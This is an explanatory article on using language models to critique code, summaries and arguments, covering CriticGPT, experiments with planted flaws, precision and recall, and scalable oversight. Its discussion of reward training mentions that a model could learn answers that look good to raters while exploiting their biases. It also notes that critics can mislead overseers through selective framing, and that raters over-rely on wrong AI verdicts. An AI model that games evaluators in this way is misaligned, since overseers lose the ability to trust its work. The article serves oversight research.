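# Automated critique of code, summaries and reasoning, and what it shows about arguments with no ground truth

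## What a critique is and how it can be checked

Automated critique is the use of language models to point out flaws in work such as a program, a summary, a calculation or an argument. Developers want it mainly to help people judge what other models write. Most research concerns work whose flaws someone can confirm by running the program or looking up the right answer. Philosophical and strategic arguments can't be checked this way, and it is much less clear whether the findings hold for them.

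A very short program is enough to show what critiques look like. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, present CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to comment on mistakes in code. They illustrate their method with a request for a Python function that makes a list of n lists. The assistant's answer works:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
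```

A contractor then edits the answer to put a bug into it:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

For n = 3, both versions print `[[], [], []]`, so the edit is easy to miss. But the original makes three lists, while the edited version makes one list and refers to it three times. This mistake is common enough that Python's documentation has a note on it, with an example in which appending 3 to the first list changes the result to `[[3], [3], [3]]`.

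One comment in the paper's illustration is that the edited function "creates multiple references to the same list", so that editing any element changes them all. This is a good critique, though slightly imprecise. Replacing an entry with a new list does not affect the others, as a post on Python's tutor mailing list (2012) shows, but changing an entry's contents in place, as `append` does, changes them all. Another comment in the illustration is that the name `n_lists` is not very descriptive. This is a nitpick, a flaw that exists but does not matter. If a critic wrote that the function crashes when n is negative, that would be a hallucinated flaw, one that does not exist, because Python treats a negative n as zero here and returns an empty list.

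Running the code settles most of this in a minute. Appending to one list confirms the bug, and calling `n_lists(-1)` refutes the claim about negative numbers. Running the code can't test the complaint about the function's name, because the program behaves the same under any name, so someone has to judge whether that complaint deserves attention.

### Terms and measures

In this example, writing the function is the *base task*, the task whose output is criticized. A *critique* is a text that points out one or more specific flaws in an answer, program, summary or argument. A *critic* is a model prompted or trained to write critiques, and a *self-critique* is a model's critique of its own answer.

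*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) defines its tasks by their inputs and outputs. The base task takes a question Q and produces an answer A. The critique task takes Q and A and produces a critique C. A further task takes Q, A and C and produces a yes or no judgment of whether the critique is valid and helpful. Any experiment that scores critics needs a person or program to make that judgment, and experiments differ a great deal in how they get it. Saunders and colleagues also train *discriminators*, models that predict whether an answer contains flaws without identifying them, which leaves a person with nothing to check.

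*Recall* is the share of real flaws that a critic reports, and *precision* is the share of its reported flaws that are real. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes both countable by splitting a critique into the smallest statements that stand on their own. The paper defines precision as the share of the critique's statements that are factual, and recall as the share of statements in a reference critique, ideally a complete and accurate one, that the critique covers. It combines precision p and recall r into a single score, 2pr / (p + r), which is high only when both are high.

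A critique's precision depends on what counts as a correct point. Suppose the three comments on `n_lists` form one critique and the reference contains only the list bug. Recall is then 1 out of 1. If precision measures whether each comment is true, it is 2 out of 3, since the remark about the name is arguably true. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) instead divides the number of points that match the reference by the total number of points made. This lowers precision to 1 out of 3, because the remark about the name matches nothing in the reference.

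Neither number measures how much a flaw matters. McAleese and colleagues compare two critiques of the same buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other raises two minor quibbles and gets nothing wrong. The first has lower precision but is arguably more useful. They therefore ask raters separate questions about whether a critique caught the known bug, missed any clear and severe problem, contains a nitpick, and contains a "fake problem", along with an overall rating. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) sorts faulty comments into finer categories, with one label for criticism of something that has no flaw and others for comments that identify a real flaw but get its severity, description or suggested repair wrong.

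### Firm and soft checks

All of these measures assume that someone can tell a real flaw from an imaginary one. The accepted way of doing so is called the *ground truth*, and its reliability varies widely. The table lists these checks from most to least reliable.

| Check | What decides whether a reported flaw is real | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle or test run | A program computes the verdict | Code, arithmetic, logic puzzles |
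| Known final answer | The answer disagrees with the recorded right one | Mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions |
| Planted flaw | A record of the error that somebody put in | Anything a person can spoil on purpose |
| Expert's marking of a natural error | A competent reader found it | Code, proofs, technical reasoning |
| Comparison with a source text | A passage contradicts the work, or contains what it lacks | Summaries |
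| Raters' agreement alone | Several people reach similar verdicts | Anything |

An *oracle* is a hand-written program that always gives the correct verdict. Saunders and colleagues use oracles for a few artificial tasks. In one, a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. A correct critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, and a few lines of code can confirm it. In another, the model must choose true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that every clause is true. A critique names a false clause, and checking it means looking up the values of the variables in that clause.

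Real programs seldom come with an oracle, only with tests that try particular inputs. A failed test can prove a flaw if the test itself is right, but a pass shows only that those inputs caused no trouble. For example, a test that `n_lists(3)` returns three empty lists passes for both the correct version and the broken one. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) treats unit tests, the small automatic tests that programmers write for single functions, as proxies for correctness that may not suit the task or the user. Flaws in programs are therefore easiest to check when someone can trigger them by running the code, and harder to check when they involve insecure design or code that nobody will be able to maintain.

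Critiques of mathematics also vary in how easily they can be checked. Anyone can recompute an arithmetic step, and a proof-checking program can verify a proof in a suitable formal language. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts mathematical steps of this kind, which have local answers to check against, with open-ended work by AI agents, which often has none. A known final answer provides only a limited check on a critique. If a solution ends in 12 and the right answer is 15, the solution contains an error, but a critic who blames line four may be wrong about where it is. A solution can also reach 15 through two errors that cancel, in which case the final answer doesn't support a critique that correctly identifies them. Experts usually check proofs in ordinary prose by reading them.

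The person who plants a flaw records what it is, so a rater only has to decide whether the critique mentions it. That is far easier than judging an unfamiliar complaint from scratch. But the record covers only the planted flaw. The illustration with `n_lists` also contains a second function, `reverse_list`, which should return a list in reverse order. It uses the slice `[:-1:]`, which only drops the last item, instead of `[::-1]`. Nobody recorded this error, which may just be a slip in drawing the figure. A critic that reported it would be right but would earn no credit for recall, and a scorer who treated every unrecorded flaw as a hallucination would penalize the critic. The three comments above have full recall when measured against the record, but only one half when measured against both bugs.

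Planted flaws may also differ from the mistakes that models make unprompted. Natural errors avoid that problem, but someone has to find them, so a collection marked by experts leaves out any errors the experts missed. McAleese and colleagues note that a person had already caught every bug in their own collection of natural bugs.

Critiques of summaries are harder to check than critiques of programs. Saunders and colleagues distinguish accuracy flaws, where a summary gives incorrect information, from coverage flaws, where it leaves out something relevant. Accuracy flaws can be checked against the source passage, at least when the passage is clear, but coverage flaws also depend on a judgement about what is relevant. In one example, a model is asked to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king, which ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve". The model's answer places the story in a medieval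 kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. Anyone can verify that the passage names Minecraft and the summary does not, but whether the summary should mention it is a judgement. That judgement is easy here but hard in many other cases, since every summary leaves out nearly everything. Labelers also judge how severe each flaw is, using four grades from minor to critical, each meant to be about twice as severe as the one below.

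The order in the table is rough. A plain contradiction between a summary and a short passage is easier to confirm than an expert's doubt about a long proof. But raters' agreement alone belongs at the bottom, because several people can share a mistake. Saunders and colleagues concede that without an objective check, a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

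Sun and colleagues define precision using a reference answer and recall using a reference critique. Both are usually missing because they take people so much work to write, so GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote them instead, and annotators rated their quality. Although the formulas are exact, a score computed this way is only as reliable as GPT-4's references and the annotators' judgment of them.

### Why people want critics

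Developers commonly train assistants on human ratings. People score or compare answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes the assistant favour answers that the reward model scores highly. This rewards whatever answers raters like, including those with flaws they miss. If careless raters give the broken `n_lists` full marks, training makes such code more likely. Saunders and colleagues worry that a model could do something worse than make random mistakes, and learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but are wrong in ways that exploit human biases.

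The problem grows as models improve, because their work becomes longer and harder to judge. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people judge AI work that is too long or too hard for them to judge unaided. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the aim as a reliable reward signal when human supervision is scarce, limited or less capable than the system being supervised. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the method has to stay reliable even when the overseer could not reproduce the system's reasoning.

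Critics are useful because a flaw is usually easier to confirm than to find. A programmer might miss the bug in `[[]] * n` ten times, but once a critic points out that the inner lists are all the same object, one call to `append` is enough to confirm it.

Saunders and colleagues connect this to complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Let V(Q, A, C) be true when a person judges that critique C identifies a real flaw in answer A to question Q. An answer is sound when no C makes V true. An unaided rater has to search everything that could be wrong with the answer to find such a C. A critic does the search and gives the rater one candidate, so the rater evaluates V only once. In their analogy, people have limited computing power and models have unlimited computing power. If people can only demonstrate solutions, models learn to solve the problems that people can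 solve themselves (the class P). If people check solutions, models can learn to solve problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify (NP). If critics help people check, models can go one level beyond NP, to questions of the form "is there an answer to which no valid critique exists?"

The analogy assumes a critic that finds a flaw whenever there is one. Real critics miss some flaws, so a critic's failure to find one is only weak evidence that an answer is sound, though one confirmed critique is enough to show that it is flawed. Hallucinated flaws waste a rater's time and, at worst, persuade the rater to reject good work. Even accurate comments can mislead through what they select. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how an overseer interprets it.

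Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Evaluating the plan may raise complex economic questions, and evaluating the answers to those may require predictions about the effects of climate change. Each attempt to break the problem down then leads back to something just as hard.

### Questions without the firmer checks

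For some questions, nearly the whole upper part of the scale is unavailable. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question *conceptual* when it has no realistically accessible right answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress on it by considering arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, but whether a given chemical causes cancer is not, because there is an accepted way to find out, even if the studies take a long time.

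A critique of an essay on free will cannot be checked against a test oracle or a known final answer. A researcher can plant an invalid inference or a misquotation in the essay, because logic and the quoted text show that these are errors. But the researcher cannot plant a false view of free will and be sure it is false. Experts can mark what they consider errors, but other experts may dispute the marks on the very points at issue.

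Cooper and colleagues assume that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions, so their dataset collects expert ratings of critiques. Suppose someone defends utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, and a critic objects that the theory breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Readers who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that this objection is sensible, and that it becomes nearly irrelevant if the defender has limited the claim to finite cases. They can therefore check the critique without settling whether utilitarianism is right, though the check still depends on their judgement.

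## Experiments with people checking summaries

Summaries of short texts are convenient for testing critiques, because people can settle many disputes by checking the source passage, and anyone who can read it can take part. In June 2022 Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used them to test whether a model's critiques help people find flaws they would otherwise miss. Some people looked for flaws alone, and others had the model's help. Some of the summaries contained a deliberately planted flaw. McAleese and colleagues later used a similar design for code.

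### The task and the model

The base task is topic-based summarization, which means summarizing what a passage says about one topic. For example, one question is about a character in a story, and another is about the duties of Azerbaijan's Prosecutor's Office. Paid contractors, called labelers, wrote more than 6,000 such questions and summaries on more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles. They aimed for two to ten sentences per summary. They typically also asked about a topic the passage does not cover, for which the right answer is blank.

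Training had three rounds. The labelers first wrote summaries, and a model learned to imitate them. They then criticized that model's summaries and rewrote them to fix the flaws. Finally they judged whether the model's own critiques were valid and helpful. After each round the researchers trained one model on all the data collected so far, so that the same model could write a summary, criticize it and judge the critique. They trained these tasks jointly because they expected the critic would then know about any mistake that the writer "knows about", whereas a separately trained critic might know less than the writer.

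The researchers can also use the third skill to rank critiques. When the model judges a critique, they compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" and call the result the helpfulness score.

### The six conditions

For each question in the experiment, the model wrote one summary and a labeler wrote two, one honest and one misleading. The labeler was told to make the misleading summary clearly wrong, but in a way that would take a reader a long time to recognize. The labeler also recorded the hidden flaw, usually one per misleading summary.

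Six labelers who had not seen the passage then took one condition each. The six conditions were the model's summary, the honest one and the misleading one, each with and without help. The labelers had to write as many different critiques as they could think of, with no time limit, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. The researchers used passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (words or pieces of words), longer than those in training, because they expected help to matter more on longer texts.

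Labelers in the assisted conditions saw up to eight critiques from the model, with duplicates removed, sorted by helpfulness score and shown with their scores. They could click a critique to copy it into their own list and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied. All labelers graded the severity of each flaw and rated the summary from 1 to 7.

The question about Azerbaijan shows how this could work. The honest summary credited the Ministry of Internal Affairs with preventing offences by the police service and ministry staff. The misleading summary replaced "the police service" with "the judges". The labeler without help listed two omissions but missed this change. The labeler with help adopted a model critique that the ministry is not responsible for preventing offences by "the judges and ministry staff". This critique catches the hidden flaw, but it also seems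 to deny that the ministry prevents offences by its own staff, contradicting the honest summary.

Overall, labelers with help found about 50% more critiques than those without. They faulted 78% of the model's summaries, against 54%, and gave those summaries an average rating of 4.9, against 5.6. They took slightly longer, mainly because they had more critiques to write. In an earlier trial, labelers found more critiques when they were given more suggestions: 0.74 per summary with none, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. They spent about six minutes in each case.

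### Why some summaries had to mislead

Bad critiques could produce equally good figures. A labeler who sees eight complaints with a button beside each may accept some that are wrong, and these raise the count and lower the rating just as good ones do.

The misleading summaries avoid this problem because each has at least one known flaw. The summaries' writers checked whether the labelers' critiques covered the hidden flaw and judged whether each of the other critiques was valid.

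| Misleading summaries only | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |

The first row is the best evidence in the paper. Each percentage has a standard error of about five points, so the 18-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though its true size could be much smaller or larger. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

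The last row suggests that labelers did not become much more gullible. But the list of critiques grew while the invalid share stayed about the same, so the figures imply that invalid critiques also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Critiques that were both valid and novel rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 per summary, which is within the noise.

These results are for flaws that people invented and hid in summaries. There was no record of the flaws in the model's own summaries, so nobody can say how much of the rise from 54% to 78% consists of real flaws. Much of it probably does, given the results on misleading summaries, but this assumes that what holds for planted flaws also holds for the model's own.

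### The limits that the paper states

Saunders and colleagues list the lack of ground truth first among their limitations. Summarization has no robust or objective process for checking either answers or critiques, and labelers may trust the model too much or make mistakes. When labelers compared critiques for helpfulness, they agreed with each other about 75% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. They agreed about as often when they compared summaries. This casts some doubt on the method's premise that critiques are easier to judge than the work itself, although ranking two critiques is not quite the same as deciding whether one is true.

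The increase in critiques was also less impressive than it looks. People found more major and critical flaws with help, but the increase was largest for minor ones. Critiques of omissions increased more than critiques of errors. Some of the critiques found with help were nitpicks, by the paper's own account.

An appendix reports an earlier version of the experiment, in which labelers compared summaries instead of listing flaws. The researchers judged their accuracy against the combined verdict of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people made individual labelers significantly more accurate, but critiques written by the model gave only small gains that could have been noise. The team dropped this design because it needed too much labeling. So the main experiment shows that model critiques help people list flaws, but not that they help people pick the better summary, which is closer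 to what developers need when they train a model on human ratings.

The task was also easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that people understand summaries well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate one, which leaves little room for critiques to help. The model had learned by imitating people from the same pool of labelers, so it was unlikely to raise a point that none of them would have thought of. Labelers still found human critiques helpful substantially more often than the model's.

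The whole approach has two further limits. Critiques can expose only the flaws that a model can put into words, and other tests in the same paper suggest that models detect some flaws they do not explain. When labelers want different things from an answer, every possible answer may draw criticism from at least one of them.

### Critiques that feed a rewrite

Much of the later work on summaries uses models instead of people to check them. A model lists the unsupported claims in a summary, and the same or another model rewrites it to remove them. An early example is *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023), from Elicit, a company that makes a research assistant. They gave models a question and the abstracts of eight papers, and asked for a summary that cites a paper for each claim. Their method checks each sentence separately against the abstracts it cites, then gives the model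 the critiques of unsupported sentences and asks it to revise the summary.

GPT-4 counted an average of 2.32 hallucinations in summaries by Anthropic's Claude 2 before revision and 1.43 after it. George and Stuhlmüller read about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with every "supported" verdict but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones, so they cut all the counts by a third, which gave estimates of 1.55 and 0.95. This correction assumes that GPT-4's precision is the same before and after revision, which is doubtful because the revision removes exactly what such a checker flags.

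Checking sentence by sentence seems to have mattered. When the two researchers simply asked GPT-4 to identify the false claims in its own summary and then revise it, the number of detected hallucinations rose by more than a third. The errors that sentence-by-sentence checking caught were often subtle, such as a slight exaggeration of a finding or a claim credited to two abstracts when only one supported it. The researchers thought they would have missed many of these without GPT-4's critiques. Non-expert contractors also had trouble, and agreed with each other on only 38% of unsupported claims.

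*MAMM-Refine* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated finding an error from explaining it, to see which step fails. The researchers used summaries in which human annotators had marked each sentence that the source did not support and explained the error. When a model was given a sentence known to be flawed, its critique named the same error as the annotator 95% to 99% of the time. When models also had to find the flawed sentences, the figure fell to about 70%, and nearly all the remaining cases were flawed sentences that the models had judged to be fine. The test measured only recall, because every sentence in it contained an error. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether a model's explanation matched the annotator's.

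They then measured what a critique adds to a rewrite. The scores below come from MiniCheck, an automatic checker that estimates how well the source supports each sentence. Higher scores mean better support.

| Version of the summary | MediaSum (interviews) | MeetingBank (meetings) | UltraChat (chat dialogues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o rewrites it without a critique | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
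| GPT-4o criticizes it, then rewrites it | 78.9 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| Full method | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 |

Rewriting summaries with a critique made them more faithful on all three datasets, while rewriting without one made them less faithful on two. The full method adds a separate step in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet discuss which sentences are unsupported, and has several copies of the models vote on the best critique and the best rewrite. These gains were measured with automatic scores. Wan and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation of the final summaries as a limitation, which they attribute to the cost and unreliability of crowd workers.

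Other repair methods also locate the error before editing the text. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) has a model mark the faulty words and name the type of error before it edits, and reports a higher rate of successful edits than earlier methods. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) updates summaries whose sources have changed by blanking out the suspect parts and filling them in again, which at least shows a reader where the edits are. The method can still miss unsupported claims or introduce new errors, according to the paper.

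### Summaries of whole books

A person can check a summary of a news article in minutes, but checking a summary of a novel may require reading the novel. Automated critiques should help most with summaries of books, but these are also the summaries for which it is hardest to establish which flaws are real. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes doubts about whether human evaluations of such long summaries can be reproduced. A book has many acceptable summaries, and its length makes each one hard to evaluate.

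Planting errors is one way around the problem. *LongNovel* (2026) tests models on 600 summaries of Chinese novels and chapters of English books, which range from 16,000 tokens to about 100,000, the length of a full novel. Half of the summaries are faithful and half contain errors. Some of the errors arose when models wrote the summaries, and other models planted the rest by altering summaries that people had written. The planted errors include wrong numbers, wrong causes and events that never happened.

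The test's main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed summaries that a model catches and the share of faithful ones that it passes. Guessing would give 0.5. At the longest length, DeepSeek-v4-flash scored 0.83, GPT-5.2-chat 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.67. At the shortest length, all three scored between 0.75 and 0.79, so length seems to lower some models' scores but not others'. The longest length had only 100 summaries, so each score there is uncertain by about 0.08 either way. The test also did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

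The models wrote out reasons for their verdicts, but the scoring counted only the verdicts, so a model could get credit for rejecting a flawed summary even if it blamed an accurate sentence. The paper's examples of failure suggest this is a real danger. Some models reported an error and then offered a correction identical to the original sentence. Others treated a change of wording, or the omission of a side detail, as a false statement.

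*CLIPPER* (2025) guards against this by pairing each true claim about a book with a nearly identical false one and giving a model credit only if it judges both correctly. A model that calls every claim false scores zero. The collection covers 479 works of fiction that average 90,000 tokens. Because it tests single claims, it provides little evidence of how well a model would search a whole summary for errors. Neither test requires a model to correct the errors it finds.

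### Errors in the human labels

Most of these scores depend on people marking the flaws correctly, but people also report flaws that do not exist. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers marked errors in short texts written from longer descriptions. Only 24% of them passed the attention checks. Experts who reviewed a sample of the marked passages found no error in slightly over half of them. The paper suggests that workers may have marked information as an error when they could not quickly find it in a long source.

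Careful annotators also appear to miss things. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check two older collections of news summaries that experts had already labeled. Two people then reviewed cases where the two models and the label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time in one collection and 87% in the other.

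In 44 of the cases, both models named a flaw in a summary that the experts had passed, and the reviewers accepted the flaw in 43 of them. In another 40 cases, both models cleared a summary that the experts had faulted, and the reviewers agreed with the models in only 27. The models may have caught flaws that the experts overlooked. But the reviewers were two of the paper's own authors, and they read the models' explanations before deciding, so the explanations may have swayed them. Saunders and colleagues used misleading summaries to address this problem, but this experiment had no similar check. Mixing in a few invented criticisms of sound summaries would have shown how easily a false explanation could persuade the reviewers.

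Some disagreements come from different definitions of a flaw. George and Stuhlmüller count any claim that the supplied source does not support as a flaw, even if it is true. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that this rule is unfair to human writers, who more often add outside facts on purpose to give context, while models more often invent them. It counts a claim as a hallucination only if no credible source can verify it, and under that definition human summaries score as more factual than model summaries. Earlier studies that checked against the source alone had found the opposite. A critic trained under one definition would report many flaws that do not count under the other.

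### Help that people rely on too much

The closest recent counterpart to the 2022 experiment concerns facts instead of summaries. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online judged whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model were accurate. More careful raters supplied the correct verdicts. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of raters to see which parts helped.

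The experiment focused on 280 sentences about which the assistant was unsure. Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, and no other form of help gave a statistically significant gain. This is because the effect of also showing raters the assistant's reasoning and verdict depended on whether the verdict was correct. When it was correct, these raters were right up to 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they did worse than the 61.5% that raters managed alone. Quotations alone raised accuracy to 79.3% when the verdict was correct and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

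A critique is more like the reasoning and verdict than a quotation, since it asserts that something is wrong and gives a reason. The labelers in 2022 also saw a helpfulness score beside each critique, which could have swayed them further. Saunders and colleagues tried attaching supporting quotations to their critiques. This saved labelers a little under a minute but did not change how many critiques they found. Highlighting the words that a critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time.

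The benefit in the newer experiment did not last. By a later round the raters had more practice, and their accuracy without help on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences the assistant was unsure about, quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and raters who saw the full output with its verdict and confidence did significantly worse than those working alone.

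## Experiments with bugs planted in code

Code can be checked more reliably than summaries. In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues published experiments in which they used planted bugs both to train a critic model, CriticGPT, and to test it. CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 generation of models and is long out of date, so its scores matter less today than how the researchers obtained them.

### Training the critic

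The researchers started with questions and answers that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT. They kept answers that were at least half Python code and paid contractors to add a subtle bug to each one, then describe the bug as if they had just found it in a code review. The contractor then had a critic model write three critiques of the edited code. If all three caught the bug, the contractor had to try a subtler one. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for the researchers. The critic model was ChatGPT at first and later an early version of CriticGPT.

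The same contractor then ranks four critiques of the edited code. Three are written by models, and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did, though they sometimes found a model's critique more helpful than their own. When the researchers tested the finished critic, nobody rated their own work.

A reward model then learns to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring critiques more likely, as in the training of assistants. The recorded bug affects this reward only through the raters' judgment. Some later experiments instead train critics directly on outcomes that a program can check.

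### Recall against precision

A critic's training and settings determine how readily it raises complaints. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and hallucinated flaws. Training alone made CriticGPT raise fewer complaints. Its critiques became much more precise, but on natural errors they could be less complete than those of ordinary ChatGPT.

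The researchers therefore added a search that runs when the critic answers. Each comment in a critique refers to a passage quoted from the code. The search forces the model to begin by quoting a passage, and generates four critiques that start this way. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces each to quote another passage, and generates four continuations of each. The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the next three produces 8, for a total of 28. The search then picks the critique with the highest value of

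r + λh

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of highlighted passages, and λ is a bonus for each passage.

Suppose a critique with two highlighted passages has a reward score of 1.0, and one with five has a score of 0.7 because some of its comments are doubtful. With a bonus of 0.05 per passage, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, and the short critique ranks higher. With a bonus of 0.20, they are 1.40 and 1.70, and the long one ranks higher. A larger bonus raises recall but lowers precision, and developers can change it without retraining the critic. The study's four settings averaged two, three, four and five highlighted passages, and the standard version of CriticGPT used the setting that averaged four.

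The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training other models. Finding out was too expensive, because they would have had to collect ratings and train a model separately for each setting.

The best balance depends on the cost of a false alarm. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer and give a formula for the expected value of a comment. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, the value is

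pS − V − (1 − p)F

where S is the cost that a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the further damage from a false alarm. For example, suppose that checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a bug that would cost an hour is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would cost only ten minutes, the chance has to exceed 75%. Trębacz and colleagues favour precision in a reviewer for working developers, who stop using a noisy tool, but accept more false alarms in the automatic checks used to train models. They add that CriticGPT itself "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

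Recall is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested reviewers on programs written by a model, so the errors were natural rather than planted. Of these programs, 110 passed the tests visible to the model that wrote them but failed a hidden set, and 150 passed both. The reviewing model blocked 10.7% of the defective programs when it read each one once. When it read each program eight times and any reading could block it, it blocked 30.0% of the defective programs but also 16.0% of the correct ones. Telling it to look for whatever the visible tests did not cover raised recall by about 31 points and false alarms by about 21.

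Dong also tried a stronger model as the reviewer. Its recall over eight readings was 26 points lower, but it blocked only 3.3% of correct programs. When Dong counted every complaint, not just those the model rated serious enough to block a program, the stronger model flagged more of the defective programs (59.1% against 34.5% for the weaker model) and more of the correct ones (34.0% against 19.3%). The comparison is imperfect because the two models ran with different sampling settings, but much of the apparent difference in skill was a difference in how readily they blocked a program.

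### CriticGPT against human reviewers

McAleese and colleagues used two sets of test programs. One contained planted bugs that they had held back from training, and the other contained errors that ChatGPT itself had made and an earlier rater had noticed. Contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT wrote critiques for comparison. They reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes per task. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%.

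On planted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of these bugs than the contractors did. The differences were smaller on natural errors:

| Comparison on natural errors | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against people alone | 62.8% |
| People with CriticGPT against people alone | 60.4% |
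| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The study's margins of two to three points are for 69% confidence intervals. The more usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide, but all three results would still be clearly above 50%.

OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), opens by stating that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This means that another contractor preferred their critiques to those of unassisted people about 60% of the time. A rater may prefer a critique for its style or length, so the planted bugs provide better evidence that the critic found real flaws.

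McAleese and colleagues say the contractors did worse than the models mainly because they made fewer comments. Some also lacked knowledge of particular Python libraries, and some of the bugs were hard. The researchers say other people could surely beat the models, so the result applies to typical paid contractors, not the best reviewers.

One of the study's examples is a function that should open files only inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's full path starts with `/safedir`. CriticGPT pointed out that this is insecure because a directory with a similar name would also pass. The path of a file in `/safedir_old`, for example, starts with the same text. This flaw is serious and easy to confirm. But CriticGPT also complained that the function opens files only for reading, which the request did not rule out, and it overstated the importance of this and other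 issues.

To estimate how much the training helped, the researchers trained critics of many sizes, up to the size of GPT-4. Without the search, CriticGPT missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT of the same size. If the trend continued, ChatGPT would need about 30 times more compute to catch as many in pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. This is a rough extrapolation beyond the largest model in the study. CriticGPT had also practised on this kind of bug, so its advantage on natural errors was probably smaller.

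### People and critics together

In the assisted condition, contractors received a form that already contained CriticGPT's critique. They could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but added new ones less often.

Teams of people working with CriticGPT wrote substantially more complete critiques than people working alone, on both planted bugs and natural errors. The teams' critiques contained fewer hallucinated flaws and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own, though more than those of unaided people. The teams were no more complete than CriticGPT alone, which suggests that the people contributed mainly by removing bad comments.

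A critic can also make fewer false claims by writing less, so the researchers compared the teams against CriticGPT alone at all four settings of the search. On natural errors, the teams achieved a combination of completeness and accuracy that CriticGPT alone could not match at any setting. But raters preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human ones about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's (60.4% and 62.8% of the time, a difference within the margin of error).

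### How much the planted bugs helped

In the most important ablation (a test that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes), McAleese and colleagues left out the planted bugs and trained critics only on ratings of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on planted bugs and also on natural errors, so training on planted bugs also helped with real mistakes. GPT-4 did the scoring in this test, and the researchers considered the results too poor to justify paying for human ratings.

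They suspect that disagreement among raters was the cause. Two people who compare critiques of ordinary code often disagree about which is better. One may value a comment about efficiency that the other considers a nitpick, and neither may know whether an obscure complaint is true. Raters agree much more often when a form describes a known bug and asks whether the critique mentions it. A reward model trained on consistent ratings has a clearer pattern to learn.

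This explanation is plausible, but the ablation does not isolate it. Many unmodified answers contain no serious flaw, so a critic trained only on them gets fewer examples of flaws worth finding. Leaving out the edited answers may also have removed about half of the rated critiques, judging by the study's token counts. Researchers could separate these effects by training two critics on the same edited programs and showing the bug descriptions to only one critic's raters.

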